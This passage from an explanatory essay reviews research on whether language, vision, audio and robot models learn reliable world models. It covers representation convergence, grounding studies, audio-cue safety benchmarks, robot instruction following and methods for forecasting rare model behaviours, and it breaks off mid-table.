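Liu and colleagues then used ordinary numbers instead of tokens and added a little noise in training to stop errors from building up. With the last 100 positions as input, the model represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly. The sequences already contained the information about gravity, but the model learned Newton's law better when it saw fewer positions at a time.

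The model with 100 positions still made better predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So learning the force doesn't improve predictions on ordinary orbits. It should help in unusual cases, for instance if a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a model based on forces to do better there, but they didn't test it. They also didn't repeat the test in which the orbit model had to learn forces from a few examples.

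### What more data and larger models change

The best measurements of the effect of scale come from text environments, which are simulations that describe in words the result of each action. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict these descriptions. Three environments are structured, with a limited set of objects and fixed rules: a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld) and a text adventure (TextWorld). Two are open-ended: a shopping site (WebShop) and a collection of software tools (StableToolBench).

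To find out whether errors build up, they let an agent complete tasks inside the model's simulation and then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is

success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent works in the real environment.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The ratios are averages over seven agents.

| Environment | Descriptions predicted exactly | Recorded examples after which more data stopped helping | Consistency ratio |
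|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 99.9% | about 20,000 | 0.96 |
| Laboratory | 98.6% | about 20,000 | 0.91 |
| Text adventure | 70.6% | about 20,000 | 0.92 |
| Shopping site | 79.1% | about 70,000 | 0.67 |
| Software tools | 48.9% | still helping at 160,000 | not measured |

Model size mattered less in the structured environments. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well there as one with 7 billion, while accuracy in the open-ended environments kept rising with size. The household model also handled new layouts and new types of room. The scores for exact prediction are low partly because the same state can have several correct descriptions. In the software tools, for example, a measure of how many words match gives 79%.

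The shopping site's low consistency ratio has a different cause. The model can't predict which products a search will return unless it has seen the catalogue. When Li and colleagues supplied the real results of the first search, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. As with Majumdar's loose bolt, the model lacked a current observation.

Variety in the data can matter more than quantity. In the laboratory, Li and colleagues compared training on 4,000 recordings of GPT-4o with training on 1,000 recordings from each of four agents. The mixed data raised the average consistency ratio for agents outside the training data from 0.83 to 0.91. In the taxi study, the noisy shortest-path model had 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path model and 14 times as much training data, yet it handled detours no better. The random-walk model was the same size as the noisy one and had less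 than three times as much data, but its training rides wandered all over the city, and it handled most detours easily.

Longer training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one. With 75% of turns replaced at random, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original study. This rose to 95% when they also trained the model to predict its own next internal state. On ordinary routes, 100% of that model's next turns were legal, but it scored only 0.71 on the test with two rides to the same corner.

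In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general-purpose language models, which they tested on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters solved 98% of the puzzles, compared with 85% for the version with 8 billion, but its score on the consistency test was only 0.25, compared with 0.18.

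Scale therefore reduces errors in situations that the data cover, and open-ended settings need more scale. A model with near-perfect ordinary accuracy can still fail in rarely visited states, because those states count for little in training. For the random-walk taxi model, the troublesome states were one in a thousand. Beckmann and colleagues suggest including more of them in the training data, which would require longer and more unusual taxi routes but no images of the streets.

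## Comparisons with people and with vision models

Researchers have a complete description of a board game or a street grid to check a model against, but they have none of the everyday world. They can instead compare language models with people, who perceive the world, and with vision models, which learn from images. If text-only models come to organise things the way people and vision models do as the text-only models get larger, they may be missing less than the access argument implies.

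### One reality behind text and pictures

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) predict that this will happen in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that as neural networks get larger and learn from more data, they come to share one representation of the world, where a representation is the list of numbers a model computes for an input. They expect this of networks trained on text and networks trained on images, because both kinds of data record the same reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, which Fast Company Middle East used as an argument against language models. Huh and colleagues think that a large enough model can infer the reality behind its data.

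"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that different models' representations will converge, because few representations suit many tasks at once and large networks tend to settle on simple solutions. This conflicts with step 3 of the access argument, because accidents of training would then affect the representations less as data and tasks accumulate.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Suppose a learner scores two things, a and b, by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

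score(a, b) = log [P(a given b) / P(a)].

If the sea appears in 2% of all scenes and in 40% of scenes with a beach, the score for sea and beach is log(0.40/0.02) = log 20 ≈ 3.0. A learner that reads about the scenes gets the same score as one that looks at them, provided that each event has exactly one description and one picture, and that neither leaves anything out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data don't meet this condition. For example, words may fail to convey a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech. The proof therefore doesn't cover what people leave out of their writing, which is what matters for the access argument.

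To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. One can't compare the two sets of numbers directly, but one can check whether the same items are close together in both. For each item, they found the k nearest pictures according to the vision model and the k nearest captions according to the language model, and counted the items on both lists:

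overlap = average of (number of shared neighbours / k).

Huh and colleagues compared each item's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10). If a lighthouse's ten nearest pictures and ten nearest captions have two items in common, its overlap is 0.2. Language models that were better at predicting text had a higher overlap with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten on average. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

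### How much of the similarity is chance

Even two unrelated models would share some neighbours. If one of them picked k neighbours at random from the n − 1 other items, each of the other model's neighbours would be among them with a probability of k/(n − 1). The expected overlap is therefore

k/(n − 1) = 10/1,023 ≈ 0.0098.

A score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this level is the same for small and large models.

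Other measures of similarity are less reliable. A common one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. The score expected by chance rises with a model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each item), so two wide models can look alike when they have nothing in common. Deeper models also have more chances to get a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

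To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They recalculated the highest score and repeated this many times to find the level c that chance alone seldom exceeds. The calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

where s is the original score, and it is zero if s is below c. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart items are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

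Similar designs can also produce a high CKA. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with each other and found a score of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after.

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself distort a trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the size of the correction depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level. If that level grows faster than the score as models get bigger, calibration can remove or reverse a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the models, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of four families.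 So it remains possible that larger models also agree more about the overall arrangement of items.

Shi and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on technical choices. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before comparing models. Without clipping, the trends for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. At least for that family, the trend is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

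### Broad categories and fine distinctions

With only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be a lorry because the collection has nothing closer. Two models can then give the same neighbour even if they measure the similarity of cars differently. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the collection in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For one vision model and one language model, the share of nearest neighbours that matched fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pictures to 0.8% with 15 million. That is still far above chance, which is below one in a million for a collection this size. The share was still 35% to 62% for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models.

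When Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection, to 1% of the pictures, the overlap between text and images stayed about the same. The models agree on broad categories but differ on details within them. In a large collection, a vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches it with the same make of car in any pose. Neither match is wrong, since a mechanic ordering parts needs to know the make, and someone squeezing past a parked car needs to know which way it faces. But edge cases often differ from ordinary ones only in a detail, such as a jack that has already slipped once, so we can learn little about edge cases from agreement on broad categories.

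Longer captions didn't remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for another set of pictures, and the agreement between text and images stopped improving at 100–250 words. On a measure that uses the order of all the distances, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Better language models didn't remove the difference either. In models stronger than those in the original study, the study's trend did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense. This gives some support to step 4 of the access argument, but the study measured how models arrange pictures and captions, and an unusual arrangement need not lead to mistakes.

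You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the important contrast is between which items are related and how far apart they are. Neighbour overlap measures relations between nearby items. To measure relations across the whole collection, they drew the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length. The overlap between the trees of language and vision models generally grew with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

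w = exp(−|log(D₁/D₂)| / τ).

D₁ and D₂ are the two models' distances, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.01, less than 6% of the original similarity remained for both neighbours and trees, and similarity also grew less with model size.

You and colleagues conclude that models converge on the structure of the whole collection as well as on neighbours. Shi and colleagues' measurements weaken this conclusion. About 88% of the links that two trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees mostly measures neighbour overlap again. Both teams' results are compatible with growing agreement about which items are close together, but neither team provides good evidence of agreement about exact distances.

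Similar representations matter more if models also use them in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) looked for the change to a model's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. A single rotation roughly converts these changes from one model to another, even for words not used to find the rotation. The researchers rotated a word's change from a text-only model and added it to the internal numbers for one region of an image in a model that takes both text and images. That model then reported a different object in that region. Julian Michael's octopus similarly needed only a few examples on land to recognise colours it had read about. For objects that people often write about, what a model learns from text can evidently connect to vision with little extra information.

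### What comes to mind and what a model can rate

Unlike vision models, people have emotions, bodies and social lives, which also shape what words mean to them. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether language models describe abstract words as people do. They asked 21 models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 nouns, such as "justice", a task people had done earlier. Another model sorted the models' answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations.

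Chlapanis and colleagues then compared how often people and models mentioned each category for each word. For example, people might often mention feelings for "hope" and seldom for "theory". The correlation is near 1 if a model's answers follow the same pattern as people's across all the words, and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The best model averaged 0.38 over the four categories, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, although the sizes of the closed models are estimates.

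A second listing experiment, with different words and categories, gave a similar result. The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate nouns from 1 to 7 on given dimensions, such as colour, emotion or movement.

| Task | Words | Best model's correlation with people | Correlation between groups of people | Were larger models closer to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List properties, first experiment | 293 | 0.38 | 0.97 | Not reliably |
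| List properties, second experiment | 235 | 0.37 | 0.92 | Not reliably |
| Rate words on 14 dimensions | 751 | 0.76 | 0.87 | Yes |

The different word lists don't explain the contrast. On the 93 words that appeared in both the first listing experiment and the rating task, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing. As with the car wash question, the models had information they didn't use until someone asked for it.

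Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. This fits the idea that models learn about words mainly from other words, but missing perception may not be the whole cause. The ability to take in images did not close the gap, and images wouldn't supply feelings anyway. Models also mentioned senses and movement about as often as people did, though not for the same words. Models trained only to predict text were moderately closer to people than models with later training, so some of the gap probably comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

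The models' answers resembled each other much more than they resembled people's. This makes the models' behaviour easier to predict, because we can learn something about the rest by testing one. It also makes a second model a poor check on the first.

### Senses and movement

Models' ratings are less like people's for content about the senses and the body. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two models from Google's Gemma 3 family more closely, and those models' ratings differed most from people's on sensory content. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, the ratings were most similar for content unrelated to the senses or movement, less similar for the senses and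 least similar for movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images as well as text, were closer to people than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM.

In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the median correlation with people's ratings of emotion, importance and ease of visualising was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. For ratings of the senses and movement, it was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. The two models differed most on ratings that depend most on sight. For example, the correlation for how strongly people experience a word's meaning through vision was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4.

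We would expect this pattern if images helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too. The correlation for actions of the foot and leg also rose, from 0.38 to 0.58, although GPT-4 had no more experience of moving a body than GPT-3.5 did. Chalmers's comparison of GPT-4 with and without images isolates the effect of images better, but it covers exam questions rather than these ratings. Text alone may also be enough to improve the ratings. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance on this kind of task. Such training gives the model more information about how people rate words, but no new experience of what the words describe.

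The comparison with averages also makes models look less human than they may be. In the earlier study, Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with individual people. For four of the six senses they tested, and for actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with a typical person about as well as two people agreed with each other.

### Colour without sight

People blind from birth also have to learn about colours from what others say. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and that they can reason about why an object has its colour. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that their knowledge of objects and events that others usually learn about by sight strongly resembles sighted people's.

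Text also contains much of the structure that people perceive in colour, and language models can learn it. Huh and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which the distances between colour words inside language models closely matched how similar the colours look to people. In the original experiment, the match improved with model size. Huh and colleagues also counted how often colours occur together in photographs, and these counts gave roughly the same arrangement of colours.

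Blind people show that someone can learn how a set of sensations is organised without having the sense that produces them. But they can still touch things, move around and ask questions, so their knowledge isn't evidence that text alone is enough for everything.

Their knowledge is also limited when an object's colour can vary, which is relevant to edge cases. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about the colours of other manufactured objects. People have a reason to mention that stop signs are red, but a mug can be any colour. To match a shirt with a pair of trousers, a blind person or a language model needs to know the colours of those particular clothes,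 which general knowledge can't supply, as with Majumdar's loose bolt.

### Similar answers and correct answers

A model can resemble people and still be wrong about the world, because people are often wrong. In Opper's poll, 28.5% of people chose to walk to the car wash, so a model that reproduced human answers perfectly would give the same bad advice just as often. Some of the tasks above have no correct answer, such as whether someone associates "justice" with anger or with a courtroom.

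Two models can also resemble each other because they share a mistake. Copies of the skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks, for example, might all miss the same unmarked tumour. Two models can also differ when both are right. An Othello model that labels discs "mine" and "yours" holds the same information as one that labels them "black" and "white", provided that both know whose turn it is. But two board positions with similar representations in one model may have very different representations in the other.

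*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why similarity can't settle what a model represents. Suppose an internal state becomes active when the model receives a picture of a dog or of a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the model is mistaken about the horse. Or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", in which case there is no mistake. Even if a second model has a state that responds in exactly the same way, the match doesn't show which description is correct.

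Landau and Keren suggest finding out which parts of the model use the state and whether it helps the model succeed at a task. In the taxi experiments, researchers did this by changing the model's internal position and checking its next turn. For the horse, researchers could give the model a task in which mistaking a horse for a dog has consequences, then see whether changing the state changes what the model does.

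## Tests of models that see, move and act

A model that mistakes a horse for a dog does more harm when steering a vehicle than when captioning a photograph. Models with cameras, microphones and arms also allow a more direct test of the access argument. If models fail in edge cases because they know the world mainly through descriptions, then models that receive pictures, sound and the results of their own movements should fail less often in those cases.

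### Proposals for learning from the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for image recognition, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In October 2026 he added that no robot can do the tasks a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Waymo's cars do carry passengers without a driver, but only in certain areas. Teenagers have spent years seeing and moving, but they also have brains that evolved for both, and the comparison doesn't show which of these advantages matters.

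LeCun wants to build systems around a world model that predicts the results of actions:

s′ = f(s, a),

where s is the current state of the world, a is an action the system is considering, and s′ is the state that would follow. The system can try out several actions in f and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Suppose a robot has to jack up a car on sheet ice. If f captures how friction works, the robot can predict that the jack will slide, even if nothing like this occurred in its training. If f only captures what usually happens to jacks, the robot will fail much as a language model would.

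Sensory data don't guarantee the better kind of f. The orbit model described earlier learned directly from planets' positions, without human descriptions, but failed to learn the law of gravitation until researchers changed how they encoded the positions. LeCun doesn't think that adding pictures to a language model is enough either. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his view that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video well but lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect.

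Richard Sutton, who helped to pioneer reinforcement learning, is more concerned with when a system learns. Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents the "big world hypothesis" that he shares with Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab. They hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations from its own experience. If they are right, a model whose parameters stop changing at release will still meet edge cases it can't handle, even if its senses are excellent. One obstacle to this continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, but Sutton considers this "totally curable".

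David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, also wants systems to learn from experience. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that his company, Ineffable Intelligence, is building "superlearners" with reinforcement learning. The company hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Those systems could lose millions of games without doing any harm, and the rules determined who had won. Learning is harder for a robot that handles real cars, because it can't make millions of mistakes and often nobody has written down what counts as a good result.

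Sutton and Silver object to learning mainly from what people have produced, not to scale itself. In his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues that methods which use growing computing power outperform others in the long run.

The rival approach keeps the language model and adds other kinds of data. The Platonic representation hypothesis gives a reason to expect this to work, because it predicts that large models will form the same representation of the world whether they learn from text or images. Many robot developers follow this approach by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further to produce movements. Most available tests involve models of this type, so they show whether adding other kinds of data to a language model helps, but they provide less evidence about the systems that LeCun, Sutton and Silver want to build.

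### Altered pictures

People can usually recognise a blurred or grainy photograph, and for years image classifiers were much worse at it. Geirhos and colleagues found in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) that the best classifiers beat people on most of the study's sets of distorted pictures, although the people saw each picture only briefly. The classifiers still got different pictures wrong than people did, but training on more pictures often reduced this difference. So for this kind of unusual input, more data improved both accuracy and predictability, contrary to step 4 of the access argument.

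Chatbots that accept images do much worse when a picture is repainted in a new style than when it is blurred. In *The Perceptual Observatory*, Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of celebrities' faces and of printed words, either with ordinary effects such as blur and noise or with an image generator that changed the style but kept the layout. In the matching task, the model had to say which of four pictures showed the same person or word as a given picture. In the pointing task, it had to find the original in a grid of four. Two people did the same tasks on a sample. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for faces, where guessing would give 25%.

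| Model (parameters) | Matching, original | Matching, blur or noise | Matching, repainted | Pointing, original | Pointing, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) | 34 | 30 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 78 | 81 | 10 | 65 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) | 51 | 65 | 32 | 98 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 25 | 30 | 26 | 45 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 55 | 68 | 32 | 85 | 40 |
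| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 78 | 84 | 43 | 72 | 31 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 88 |

Blur and noise did almost no harm, which fits the progress since 2021. Repainting hurt every model that could do the task without it, but people lost only 11 or 12 points.

Size helped much more with the originals than with the repainted faces. One can measure this as

gain per doubling = (score of large model − score of small model) / log₂(ratio of their sizes).

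The largest Qwen model has 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, or about 4.6 doublings. Between the two, scores on the pointing task rose by about 16 points per doubling on the originals ((98 − 25)/4.6) and about 5 on the repainted faces ((48 − 25)/4.6). Scores did not always rise with size, as the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did worse at pointing than the 12-billion-parameter version.

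The models in each family use nearly the same vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, and only the language part grows. This limits how well the result supports the claim that scale doesn't help. Anvekar and colleagues therefore tested whether a bigger language model can make up for a nearly unchanged vision encoder, and found that it does so unevenly. They recommend enlarging and training both parts together, which their experiment did not test.

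Some of the scores probably reflect something other than how well the models see. A version of the model InternVL3.5 that reasons in writing before it answers got only 4% right when it matched the original faces. Random guessing would have scored much higher, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. In another task, the models received the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth in the original face and had to mark them in the repainted one. The smallest Qwen model scored 85% and the largest 40%. Because repainting preserves the layout, a model could score well by copying the positions it had received, and the smallest one may have done only that.

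### Hearing a cue without acting on it

Speech is a good test of added senses because a transcript leaves out who is speaking, how they sound and who else is in the room. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process audio directly. In the most relevant tasks, the words are harmless and only the sound calls for a different response. For example, a child asks how to drill holes in a wall, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. A response passes if it mentions the audio cue and either declines or adds a warning. The instructions reminded the models each time that the voice and background might matter.

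A model could fail because it didn't notice the child. To check, the researchers played the same recordings and asked the model whether the speaker was a child or an adult. They asked similar questions about the other cues. In the table, the first figure in each pair is how often the model noticed the cue when asked, and the second is how often it responded to the cue without being asked.

| Model | Child speaking | Slurred speech | Child in the background |
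|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 90% / 0.5% | 61% / 13% | 92% / 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 58% / 0% | 93% / 3% | 39% / 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% / 49% | 90% / 40% | 64% / 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% / 40% | 93% / 76% | 85% / 43% |
| Kimi-Audio | 1% / 0.3% | 72% / 1% | 43% / 2% |

Kimi-Audio seldom recognised a child's voice, so better voice recognition might help it. Qwen3-Omni recognised the child nine times out of ten but almost never took this into account.

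The researchers also told the models about the cue in writing, with a sentence such as "The speaker is a child". Let A be a model's pass rate when it has only the sound, T its pass rate when it also has the written cue, and R the best pass rate among three strong text models that read the same information. The shortfall then has two parts:

R − A = (T − A) + (R − T).

Putting the cue in writing removes the first part of the shortfall but not the second. For Gemini 3 Pro and the child's voice, the first part is 45.5 of the 53 points and the second is 7.5. When asked, the model failed to recognise only about a sixth of the children, so most of the 45.5 points must come from cues that it could hear but didn't act on. For an angry speaker who asks about a dangerous tool, the parts are 15.7 and 56.8 points, so the main problem is that the model doesn't try to calm the speaker down even when it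 reads that they are angry.

Most of the speech is synthetic. When Wang and colleagues had three adults re-record some of it, average pass rates changed by no more than 3.2 points. Those recordings don't include children's voices or slurred speech. The cues are also deliberately obvious, so models may do worse with subtle ones.

These failures resemble the car wash problem, in which models had the relevant fact and gave the usual answer anyway. The audio contained information that a transcript would have left out, but the models mostly responded as if they had only the transcript. Written reasoning helped Qwen3-Omni more in one case, raising its pass rate from 0.5% to 49% when there was a child in the background, although its ability to notice the child hardly changed.

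A new sense can also cause new failures. In another task, two speakers read identical accounts of their qualifications, and the model had to say who was more suitable for a job. In one example, Qwen3-Omni chose the male voice whichever speaker came first. A model that only read the two identical texts could not have made this mistake. Across tests of this kind, models remained neutral in only 2.8% of cases, and in 14.3% when the question offered a neutral answer.

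### Working out which actions are possible

Acting adds another difficulty because instructions seldom mention everything that could get in the way. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this in simulated rooms that the model explores through text. A model asked to clear a workbench may find a mug it can lift, a stain that needs a cloth, and a 50-kilogram cable spool that it needs a second robot to move. Perception can't be the problem here, because the model can get the spool's weight as a number.

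Twelve of the 15 models in the test carried out at least 85% of simple commands, such as putting a cup on a table. The best models also noticed most of the unstated obstacles. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 92.5% of tasks in which two robots were told to cooperate, and in 91.0% of those in which it had to work out from an object's weight that one robot wasn't enough. GPT-4o succeeded in 90.0% and 77.5%. The leading models scored lowest, at 32% to 53%, on tasks that combine cooperation with finding tools and other difficulties. These tasks need more steps, so the low scores don't measure the effect of unstated obstacles alone.

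Models with similar overall results had different weaknesses. GPT-4o succeeded in 74.7% of all tasks and DeepSeek-R1 in 73.9%. But on tasks that involved picking out an object by comparing properties, such as finding the heaviest of several cups, GPT-4o succeeded 77.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 41.9%. When the models had to recognise that a job needed two robots, DeepSeek-R1 was ahead by seven percentage points. Overall success rates would therefore be a poor guide to which model will fail at a given task.

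Larger models did much better in Wang and colleagues' tests, although they call the problem "irreducible to scaling". Among the Qwen2.5 models, success at recognising that a job needed two robots rose from 1.5% with 3 billion parameters to 13.5% with 7 billion and 65.4% with 72 billion. Success at comparing properties rose from 0.6% to 57.4%. Scale removed most of the smallest model's failures, but many remained. Training the smallest model on successful examples raised its success on simple commands from 0.6% to 76.3%, but on jobs that turned out to need two robots only from 1.5% to 5.5%.

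In another experiment, the models received a complete description of the rooms at the start, so they didn't have to explore. This helped with some tasks but hurt with others, which suggests that lack of access to information wasn't the main difficulty. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, success in tasks that need a tool rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, since it no longer had to search for the tool. But its success in tasks that turn out to need two robots fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. The model apparently overlooked the weight of the table more often when the description also included everything else about the rooms. DeepSeek-V3 also did worse on these tasks with the full description, by nine points.

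A camera on a robot would supply even more irrelevant detail than these descriptions. Access to more information helps when the system is missing a fact it would otherwise have to look for, but it can make the task harder when the system has to identify which of many available facts matters.

### Robots that do the usual thing

We might expect robots to have the opposite weakness from text-only models, because they have plenty of contact with objects but less with language. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, found a clear case in π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. It succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at 40 standard tasks in a simulator, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Hou and Zhao then kept the objects on the table in the same positions and changed the instructions to create 59 new tasks. They checked that each task was physically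 possible and ran it 20 times.

| Change to the instruction | Example | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Put the bowl on the plate | 750 of 800 |
| Different object | Pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl | 223 of 760 |
| Different description of which object | The bowl beside the plate instead of the one beside the ramekin | 11 of 100 |
| Different action | Open the drawer | 19 of 60 |
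| Different destination | Put the bowl on the stove | 0 of 260 |

The standard tasks usually pair each arrangement of objects with a single instruction, so the rules "do what the instruction says" and "do what one normally does with this arrangement" fit the training data equally well. The model seems to have learned something close to the second. This is the situation in step 3 of the access argument, but here the system sees the objects it moves, so the cause can't be that it knows them only through descriptions.

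The model's failures on new destinations were also easy to foresee for anyone who knew that the training data had only one instruction per table. The model probably keeps carrying the bowl to the usual place, since an earlier study that Hou and Zhao cite found that such models make the same movements even when the instruction is meaningless. Nobody could have predicted this from the 93.8% success rate alone, or the trouble with detours in the taxi study from near-perfect accuracy on ordinary routes.

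More varied instructions helped, but only on a small scale. After 56 demonstrations of one new task, the robot's success at that task rose from about 4% to 90%. When Hou and Zhao trained it on five new tasks and one standard one, it succeeded in 14 of 50 attempts at the new ones, up from none. When they added the other standard tasks to the training data, it succeeded in only 2 of 50. They interpret this as a fundamental limitation of current robot models. Their evidence doesn't establish that, because they used a method that trains few parameters and ran it on a single consumer graphics card. With a larger training run, the robot might learn many instructions at once. But more hours of camera footage with the same instructions wouldn't supply the varied language it lacked.

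## Forecasts of rare behaviour

The robot's 93.8% success rate on standard tasks did not indicate that it would always fail to put the bowl on the stove. Chatbot developers have a similar problem on a larger scale, because they test thousands of queries and users send billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that events nobody saw during development are then likely to become prominent in use. Statistical methods can estimate how likely such events are without explaining why a model fails, so they can work whether or not missing perception is the cause.

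### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same query harmlessly a thousand times and harmfully the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability, p. If a tester tries each query once, one with a p of one in a thousand and one with a p of one in a billion will both almost certainly look safe, but their p values show that the first is a million times more likely to cause a failure.

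Let Q(n) be the value of p that one query in n exceeds. The riskiest of n user queries should have a p of roughly Q(n). A test with 1,000 queries gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), and the aim is to forecast values such as Q(100,000).

Extending the trend in p itself doesn't work, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If p rose from 0.1% to 1% and kept growing tenfold, it would soon reach 1,000%. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each p to a score that can take any value:

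ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. The statistics of extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, and reversing the conversion gives its p.

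On such a line, each tenfold increase in n divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has p = 0.1% and the top 1 in 1,000 has p = 1%. The factor is then 6.91/4.61 = 1.5, which gives the last two rows of the table.

| Query's rank | −log p | ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
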